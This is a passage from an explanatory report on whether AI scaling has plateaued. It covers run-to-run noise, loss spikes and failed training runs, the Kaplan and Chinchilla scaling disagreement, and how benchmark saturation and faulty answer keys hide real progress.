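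The low run left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and it did much worse on logic. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that roughly one run in three may fail like this, though three runs are far too few to estimate that rate. They give a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other properties hardly changed between seeds, with all three models reasoning in Greek at similar length. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had already reported that some seeds were consistently better than others and that results on two small datasets fell into two separate groups.

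### A cheap substitute for reruns

Few researchers can train every model ten times, so Heineman and colleagues tested whether a single run could be used to estimate the noise between runs. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differed only in initialisation and ten that differed only in data order, and compared the variation in their scores with checkpoint noise, the variation between checkpoints at the end of one run. Benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also had high noise from initialisation (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86), where R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Measuring checkpoint noise requires no extra training, because developers save checkpoints anyway, and about 20 checkpoints are enough for a good estimate on most benchmarks.

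They then combined it with a measure of how well a test separates models:

signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest score − lowest score) / mean score] / checkpoint noise

The highest and lowest scores come from a group of models trained with similar compute. On HellaSwag, the ratio was about 40 at the compute of a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 8 at the compute of a 32-billion-parameter model, mostly because the larger models' scores were closer together. On benchmarks where the ratio among small models was higher, those models were more likely to rank training datasets in the same order as larger models did (R² = 0.63).

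Noise in a large model's scores also limits what a forecast can show. Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tests and found larger errors on tests where the scores varied more between its last checkpoints (R² = 0.43). If a model misses its predicted score by less than its scores vary between checkpoints, the miss isn't evidence of a plateau.

Variation between checkpoints is an imperfect substitute for variation between runs. A high R² means that benchmarks that are noisier between checkpoints also tend to be noisier between runs, but the amounts of noise may still differ. More importantly, the checkpoints all come from one run. If something went wrong early in that run, it affects all of them, and their scores can be close together but too low.

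### Why loss is steadier than scores

Loss is an average over a huge number of token predictions. Ajroldi and colleagues computed theirs on 838 million tokens, so a slight change in the probability of one token barely affects the average. Multiple-choice answers are scored as either right or wrong. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probabilities, a tiny change in its parameters can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a typical test has only a few hundred or a few thousand questions to average over.

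Heineman and colleagues tested this on the same benchmarks. Instead of counting right answers, they computed bits per byte, the form of loss mentioned earlier, on the text of the correct answers. For models with 1 billion parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio of the average over 30 tests rose from 10 to 31.5. On a set of competition mathematics problems it rose from 1.9 to 88.6, partly because models of that size solve so few of the problems that counting right answers leaves almost nothing to compare. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints also helped, though less.

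This makes a surprise in the loss worth more than a surprise in a score.

### Seed noise against a doubling of compute

How much noise matters depends on the size of the effect being measured. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the best achievable loss at compute C as 1.030 + 60.894 · C^−0.084. Training the model in their seed study took about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the formula predicts that doubling that compute lowers the loss by about 0.10. Seed noise of 0.0027 is less than 3% of that reduction, and noise three times as large would be about 8%.

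The gain from doubling compute shrinks as models grow, so it is harder to distinguish from noise between runs at larger scales. Under the 2022 formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, each doubling of optimally allocated compute removes about 10% of the reducible loss. The table compares that gain with the two measured noise levels, pessimistically assuming that noise stays the same at every scale. The percentages are rough because the table mixes losses from different texts.

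| Starting compute (FLOP) | Loss reduction from a doubling | Noise of 0.0027 as a share of it | Noise of 0.0082 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.065 | 4% | 13% |
| 10²³ | 0.032 | 8% | 26% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.016 | 17% | 52% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.011 | 25% | 74% |

At the higher noise level, a comparison of two runs could not reliably detect the effect of a single doubling of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP. A serious plateau would have a larger effect. If the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP reduced loss by only half of the expected 0.046, the shortfall of 0.023 would be nearly three standard deviations at the higher noise level and more than eight at the lower one. Ordinary seed noise is therefore a poor explanation for a large shortfall in loss reduction.

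Seed noise is a much better explanation for a disappointing benchmark score. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, models with 3.33 billion parameters scored 3.6 to 3.9 points higher on the group average than models with 1.34 billion, or a little under 3 points for each doubling in size. If seed noise on a single test has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of 2.8 points (2 times √2), so luck alone could hide the whole gain from a doubling or make it look twice as large.

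Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs that a reliable comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

runs, where σ is the seed noise. Their own largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required 11 runs of each recipe, and an effect of 3.2 points would have required 40. For a gain of 3 points and seed noise of 2 points, the answer is 10. For the loss at 10²³ FLOP, even with noise of 0.0082, two runs of each recipe would be enough to detect a doubling.

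### From small models to the frontier

All of these figures come from fine-tuning or from models far smaller than the ones people argue about. Developers do not train a frontier model twice just to see how much the result varies. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens. Each took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 10²⁶. Reruns are rare even at academic scale. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters but repeated only two configurations, both at 3 billion. For the rest, they relied on the spread across checkpoints.

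A frontier model's loss probably varies little between runs. Small batches made the noise worse in Ajroldi and colleagues' study, and large runs use large batches, which average each adjustment over more text. Forecasts also give some indirect evidence. The most accurate predictions of loss for Marin's Delphi runs were off by an average of 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOP. Those errors include the effect of seed noise, so seed noise at that scale is probably not much higher than 0.005.

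Benchmark noise also seems to fall with model size. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, seed noise dropped from 0.56 to 0.03 points on one source of text and from 0.41 to 0.09 on another as the models grew from 1.34 to 3.33 billion parameters. Each case used only three seeds, so the exact size of the drop means little. At 3.33 billion parameters, training on a new random selection of documents from one of the sources moved the score by 0.45 points, five times as much as changing the training seed. A rerun on fresh data should therefore differ from the original by more than seed noise alone.

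Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in four models from the open OLMo 2 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. The figures below are percentages of each model's mean score.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
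| ARC Challenge (science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The noise falls a lot on mathematics and programming tests but hardly at all on some others. Part of the drop occurs because the formula divides by the mean score, so a model that solves more problems will look less noisy even if its score varies by just as many points.

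Post-training adds uncertainty that the pretraining studies don't measure. The fine-tuned model in the Greek study was larger than any model in the pretraining seed studies, and its scores varied the most. Its fine-tuning was light, so the result may not apply to a large laboratory's methods. But companies publish scores for models that have been through both pretraining and post-training, so noise from either stage can affect those scores.

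The biggest weakness of the inference is that a handful of reruns will usually miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three reruns and 59% with five. Five good runs in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

All 40 of Van der Wal and colleagues' runs at the four smaller sizes trained normally, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and ended with clearly lower accuracy. Two failures in ten runs are consistent with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%, and they do not prove that failures become more common with size. Still, a researcher who stopped at 160 million parameters would have concluded that training was very stable, and one who trained three models at 410 million would have had nearly an even chance of seeing no failures and concluding the same.

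## How does a large training run go wrong, and how would anyone know?

The loss jumped visibly in the two failed runs in van der Wal and colleagues' study. A failure is harder to notice when the loss falls smoothly but ends too high. One flawed recipe misled much of the field in this way for about two years.

### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. Usually the loss returns to its old level within a few steps. If it doesn't, the run has diverged, and engineers have to resume from a checkpoint saved before the spike.

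An early public record is the logbook of OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 992 graphics chips. According to *OPT* (2022), hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. This saved the run, but the model no longer followed its original recipe, so a forecast based on that recipe would not strictly have applied.

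Spikes are still common. The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the training logs of six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026). To count spikes in the same way for every run, they computed

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where m is the median loss over a recent stretch of training and MAD is the median distance of the losses from that running median. The factor 1.4826 turns MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation if the fluctuations are normally distributed. A spike begins when z exceeds 5.

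The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, had 376 spikes. The run went back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, and 222 of the spikes (59%) were in stretches of training that the team discarded. Near step 199,555, for example, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Restarting from step 196,000 got training past that point, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The finished model's loss curve shows none of this, because it leaves out the discarded stretches.

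The number of loss spikes is a poor measure of how good a model is. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter K2 models were trained on the same batches of text, and their loss curves had nearly the same shape, even though the smaller model had four times as many spikes in its final training history. Marin found that its 32-billion-parameter model was well ahead of Marin's earlier models at equal compute even while the loss was spiking, although the training data differed.

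The causes vary a lot. In *InfiX-V1* (2026), they were mostly low numerical precision and extreme values inside the network. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated thousands of times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks helped only temporarily, because they did not remove the extreme values behind the spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after long training, so short test runs would miss them.

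### Recipes that fail only at scale

Some settings work well in small models but fail in large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues studied this with little compute by training small models at high learning rates, which reproduced two known problems of large models. In one, the attention logits, which set how much each token draws on the others, grow too large. In the other, the raw output scores drift away from the log probabilities they should represent. Fixes used in large models also worked in the small ones. In two cases, the team could predict an instability before it appeared by tracking how quantities inside the network changed with scale.

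According to Marin's retrospective, its training recipe had been stable at 8 billion parameters and in a trial at 70 billion, but at 32 billion it produced many more loss spikes. The team limited the size of parameter updates and skipped suspicious steps, but by step 80,000 it could no longer prevent serious spikes. Rebuilding the optimizer's stored statistics helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer worked until the loss began to climb.

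Marin stopped the spikes by switching to an architecture with QK-norm, which rescales the vectors that produce the attention logits to keep the logits from growing too large. The loss rose after the switch but recovered within about 10 billion tokens. Marin had considered QK-norm at the start and partly blames "some hubris" after the 8-billion-parameter run for leaving it out.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recorded case of a false plateau. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In the first runs, the loss fell as expected. Then the router began distributing tokens more and more unevenly, and some experts collapsed. The loss stopped falling, and benchmark scores stopped improving.

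With only those two curves, an observer could easily have concluded that scaling had reached its limit. But the team also tracked how unevenly the router was loading the experts:

MaxVio = (highest load − mean load) / mean load

This number rose sharply as the experts collapsed. Three fixes each helped for a time. The team then made six changes at once, including a new load-balancing method and higher numerical precision, and the next run reached a lower loss with no spikes. Because they made the changes together, they don't know which mattered.

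### Failures that leave a smooth curve

A badly planned learning rate schedule causes no spike in the loss. A run can also be hard to judge before the learning rate has come down. The larger K2 models kept the rate at its peak throughout pretraining. In the next stage, the rate fell to a tenth of that peak, and the largest model's loss dropped from 0.81 to 0.65. Some of that drop came from further training on new data, but anyone who compared the model with a rival before this stage would have underestimated it.

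The order of the training text can also cause trouble. Near the end of Marin's run, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. This suggested a problem with the data, and the team found that their shuffling method could put similar documents close together. They then repeated the last 32,000 steps from the same checkpoint with better shuffling and a different selection of mathematics and code. The average benchmark score rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 29.3 to 42.7.

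This is a rare example of a rerun at equal compute, although it covers only the final sixth of the training steps. The new data probably account for part of the improvement, especially in programming.

Chips can also miscalculate without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite six interruptions that Meta attributed to such errors in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and trained identical models on each one and on a healthy machine. In the worst case, the error in one training step was about 5% of the size of the correct gradient, which determines how each parameter should change.

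During pretraining, the loss on machines with silent corruption stayed close to the healthy machine's, but the parameters drifted apart. In fine-tuning, some of the faulty machines produced loss spikes that could ruin the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found that the loss often looks normal despite the corruption. Silent corruption can therefore damage a model unnoticed, but it can't explain why the loss is too high if it leaves the loss unchanged.

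Benchmark scores can also drop sharply while the loss looks normal. During the later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 model, one checkpoint scored about 28 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 15 points lower on GSM8K. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. If the team had released the low-scoring checkpoint, the model would have looked like a failure.

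### The fault in the GPT-4.5 run

In a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team described several problems with seemingly unrelated symptoms. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the conversation with quotations, reports that team members voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software library. OpenAI used its own code for most operations but relied on PyTorch for a few rare ones, so it hit a case that most other users never encountered. Fixing that bug removed all the symptoms.

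The crashes had happened only once every hundred to thousand steps. *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated excerpts from the conversation, quotes one team member calling that rate "very easy to dismiss." When asked how often a run looked bad and then turned out fine, the team said about half the time.

None of the quoted remarks suggests that the bug made the finished model worse. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* refers to "silent correctness failures", but the quotations do not support so strong a claim. The team did mention a "big performance boost" after solving some problems, but this probably means faster training, because the speaker then discussed the estimated finishing date.

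*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that OpenAI discovered during GPT-4.5's training run that parts of its held-out code had been copied from public sources. The report gives no source for this claim. Such copying would make the measured loss look too low, so it could not explain a shortfall, though it could hide one.

### A flawed recipe that passed for a law

The disagreement between two scaling studies shows how a mistake in the recipe can affect many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power law with model size, data and compute, and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Since C = 6ND, where N is model size and D is the number of tokens, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. The advice, mentioned earlier, to spend most of any extra compute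 on model size was based on this result.

Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the number of training tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of training compute (C^0.50). Ten times the compute then calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens.

Their loss formula gives a rough estimate of how much worse models would have been under the 2020 rule. The table assumes that a developer starts with the best split between parameters and data at 10²¹ FLOP, then follows the 2020 rule.

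| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, best split | Reducible loss, 2020 rule | Reduction from the last tenfold, 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.639 | 0.639 | – |
| 10²² | 0.449 | 0.457 | 28% |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 0.339 | 26% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 0.260 | 23% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 0.204 | 21% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 0.163 | 20% |

The reduction stays at 30% with the best split but keeps shrinking with the 2020 rule, so the 2020 rule's points on a logarithmic plot bend away from the straight line, just as they would in a true plateau. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would get a loss that a well-planned run could reach with about a fourteenth of the compute. No single run would look wrong, and a ladder that followed the same rule would have the same bend.

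*BLOOM* (2022) reports that the developers of this open model with 176 billion parameters changed their plan during training, adding 25 billion tokens of repeated data after the new results appeared.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because the 2020 study had not adapted its learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) later reproduced the 2020 result on two text collections and found three other causes.

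The first was leaving out the computation in the model's last layer, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for a large share of the compute in a small model and very little in a large one. Leaving it out makes small models appear to need less compute than they do, so they seem to be the best choice at small compute budgets, and the best model size appears to grow faster with the budget than it really does.

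The second was the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. A warm-up of fixed length uses up much of a short run. At small budgets, this favours small models that train on more text, which again makes the best model size appear to grow too fast. The third was that the optimizer's settings were not tuned separately for each scale.

After correcting all three, Porian and colleagues got results that agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Contrary to the original suspicion, careful learning-rate decay was not essential.

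*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the gap to a simpler cause, which is that the 2020 study left out the embedding parameters (which represent the tokens of the vocabulary) and used small models, where those parameters make up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the 2022 study under these conditions, they got scaling exponents close to the 2020 ones. This explanation overlaps with the point about the last layer, but it leaves less of the gap to be explained by warm-up and tuning.

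Two years earlier, Chinchilla had beaten Gopher with the same compute, which showed that its training recipe was better. A competing run can reveal that a recipe is bad long before anyone understands what was wrong with it.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, was another widely discussed disappointment. Meta described it as one of the smartest language models, with 288 billion active parameters, and said it beat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on some tests. Its executives never publicly committed to a release date.

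The rest comes from unnamed people cited in Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). They said the internal release target had slipped from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were reportedly struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff doubted whether it was enough of an advance to release. They also said "training challenges" had held it back. Meta declined to comment.

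Patel and colleagues offer a more detailed explanation, which they present as their belief. They think Meta chose a form of attention that splits text into fixed blocks, making it harder for the model to follow long chains of reasoning, and that Meta lacked the tests to notice in time. They also say Meta changed the routing method and the source of web data partway through training, and made some architectural choices without proper small-scale tests.

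Behemoth may also have been only a modest step up in compute from Llama 3. If it trained on about 30 trillion tokens, the figure in Meta's announcement, it used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 1.4 times as much as the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 2022 formula, such an increase lowers the reducible loss by about 5%, although a mixture-of-experts model like Behemoth should get more out of the same compute. Patel and colleagues suggest a higher token count, which would mean Behemoth used two to three times as much compute as the Llama 3 model.

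Crouse (2025) noted in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* that critics were asking at the time whether large models had reached a plateau. Behemoth is poor evidence of a plateau. If Patel and colleagues are right, Behemoth was a bad run, but outsiders would need its loss curve and the forecast from its scaling ladder to confirm that.

### Telling a bad run from a plateau

A bad run and a true plateau both do worse than forecast from smaller runs. But a bad run's loss curve often departs from the expected path at a particular step, which engineers may be able to match to a change in the data, code or hardware. A repaired rerun, or a rival's run with the same compute, also does better than the bad run.

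Developers can check during a run whether the loss is departing from its expected curve. The K2 team trained four of its models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same collection of text, with settings scaled together. When the team divided each model's loss by its final value, the four curves nearly coincided. A developer could compare a new run with that shared curve by dividing the run's loss by its forecast final loss. This would catch a collapse like Trinity's, but not a bad training recipe that the small models share.

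Outsiders can rarely diagnose a bad run directly, because they seldom see a company's forecasts or the stretches of training it discards. The best evidence they can get instead is a rival's success at similar scale. If one company gets the expected improvement from a given amount of compute, scaling still works at that level, and another company's failure must have some other cause. Several failures are weaker evidence than one success, because the companies may share a faulty training recipe, as many did before Chinchilla.

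Even this comparison requires knowing how much compute each model used. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that some estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4 at 10²⁷ FLOP and others nearer 10²⁶. Under the 2022 formula, the gap between those estimates amounts to a difference of about 30% in reducible loss. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which could look like evidence of a plateau if the higher estimate is right, but a fairly ordinary result if the lower one is.

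Post-training makes the comparison even harder. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That could be because Anthropic's pretraining was better or because it did more post-training for code, and we can't tell which from the coding scores alone.

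## When does a benchmark stop showing progress?

Even when a training run goes well and the loss falls as forecast, the new model can score hardly better than the old one because the old one was already near the highest possible score. Near the top of a benchmark, equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. Faults in the test can also limit the highest possible score to 80% or even lower.

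### Equal steps in ability, smaller steps in score

A common model of test-taking is the logistic curve, the same S-shaped function that turned loss into accuracy in the two-stage forecasts:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and P is the chance of a right answer. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by e, or about 2.72.

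A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1 of answering a question correctly. One more unit of ability raises them to 2.72 to 1, which is a score of 73%. A model that scores 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and one more unit raises them to about 52 to 1, which is a score of only 98%. The last column of the table divides each gain by its sampling standard error on a 500-question test.

| Starting score | Score after one more unit of ability | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
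|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A difference must be about two standard errors to be statistically significant, so a 500-question test can't reliably detect a one-unit gain in ability in a model that already scores 99%. Even if ability grew at a steady rate, the scores would flatten, and the chart would look like one offered as evidence of a plateau.

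Plotting log odds instead of raw scores fixes this in principle, because a rise from 95% to 98% then looks about as large as a rise from 50% to 73%. A rise from 2% to 5% on a very hard new test, which is just as easy to overlook, also looks about as large. In practice, tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the curve for the whole test less steep than the curve for a single question. The method also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which is often false.

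### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how saturated a benchmark is from its published scores. It calls a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, as reasoning models did. The definition of saturation doesn't include human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

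In the February version of the study, Akhtar and colleagues wrote that further improvement on a saturated benchmark is not possible. In the later conference version, they wrote only that the benchmark cannot statistically distinguish further improvement. The second wording is better because a stronger model may well exist even if the benchmark can't show it.

Their saturation index compares the spread of the top five scores with the uncertainty in those scores. If s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of questions, then

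SE(s) = √[s(1 − s) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 if the top five models' scores are close together and close to 0 if they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. Their formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points for that difference, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

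To choose their sample, they reviewed 61 reports from major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, regular use and up-to-date results, then added others to cover a wider range of designs. The final sample has 52 public and 8 private benchmarks.

Of these 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed many properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Those written by experts were also less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks seemed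 to last longer than English ones, but mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

Private tests were no less saturated than public ones. Hiding the questions stops models from memorising them, but a test also saturates when models really improve. The comparison included only eight private tests, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from hiding the questions.

The study's main weakness is how it handles the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for it, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. Their index has no term for the distance to any ceiling. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that this is stagnation, but it could also be a low ceiling caused by faulty questions. The index would be the same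 in both cases, so it can't show whether models have stopped improving on the test or the test can no longer measure their improvement.

The uncertainty is also partly an assumption. The usual formula for sampling error divides by the number of questions, n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, which treats a 500-question test as if it had 22 questions. They did this so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. Some extra uncertainty is reasonable because training runs differ by chance, but they chose the amount rather than measuring it. The last column below recalculates the index for their five worked examples with the full number of questions.

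| Benchmark | Questions | Top-five spread in points | Published index | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

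Only LiveBench would still count as highly saturated, and only just. Across all 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found that this change barely affects the ranking by saturation (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same category. Their ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated.

The result on test size also follows partly from the formula for the index. Because the formula includes n, a larger test gets a lower index for the same spread of scores. Writing more questions is still good advice, since it reduces sampling error.

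### When the answer key is wrong

If a share c of the questions is sound and nobody can pass the rest, a model that passes a share P of the sound questions has an expected score of c × P, which can't exceed c. A perfect model would score 90% on a test with 10% impossible questions, and someone who didn't know about the faulty questions would think the model still had much room to improve.

Even the most widely used tests have such faults. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates from a manual check that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, with errors in more than half of the virology questions examined. The checkers looked up the original sources of questions where they could, and found it difficult to correct the errors automatically.

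Harder tests can have far more errors in their answer keys, because few people can check the answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Published research directly contradicted the official answer to 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions, according to the passage quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers also kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. A question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

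FrontierMath shows how such faults can look like a limit of the models. The benchmark has several hundred original problems, many of which take researchers hours. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in its best single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. All the models Epoch AI had tried on its benchmark solved 57% between them, and it estimated that further attempts would not bring the total above 70%. It assumed that 10% of the problems had errors, up from its original estimate of 7%, leaving about 20% that were probably beyond the models of the time.

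In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. The corrected version came out in June. It fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

If a third of the problems were impossible as written, the highest achievable score was about 67%, close to the 70% that Epoch AI thought current models could reach. This doesn't prove that the models could have solved every sound problem, since they had solved only 57% and Epoch AI's 70% was a rough guess. But errors in the benchmark may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' mathematical ability.

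Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed much the same. If so, the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. A faulty benchmark can therefore still rank models reasonably well while badly misrepresenting how much progress is left to measure.

### Two benchmarks that OpenAI dropped

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test it had put together in 2024. It has 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and discusses whether the models or the test explained the small gain.

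OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. For example, one task required a function named "get_annotation", although that name wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

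That makes 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be about 83.6%. With a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the last six months is about 0.35 units of ability on the logistic curve. With the lower ceiling, the same rise is from 90% to 97% of the sound tasks, or about 1.25 units. Progress over this period, which looked slow, may therefore have been more than three times as large as it appears from the raw scores.

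The higher figure is only illustrative, because the ceiling wasn't a strict limit. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and there were signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. OpenAI gave this contamination as its other reason for dropping the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, audited 100 randomly chosen tasks from it. Many of the hidden tests barely checked the required function. In one task, the tests required incorrect behaviour, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

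OpenAI later published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 without naming a replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

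By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so some broken tasks must be passable. The most common fault the engineers found, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, was tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. Faults that reject correct work hide progress near the top, but others inflate scores by accepting bad work, so the highest possible score isn't simply 100% minus the error rate.

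Some newer tests don't need an answer key. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a benchmark of 68 math problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a model has to prove or disprove the statement. The person who translates a problem into Lean could still make a mistake.

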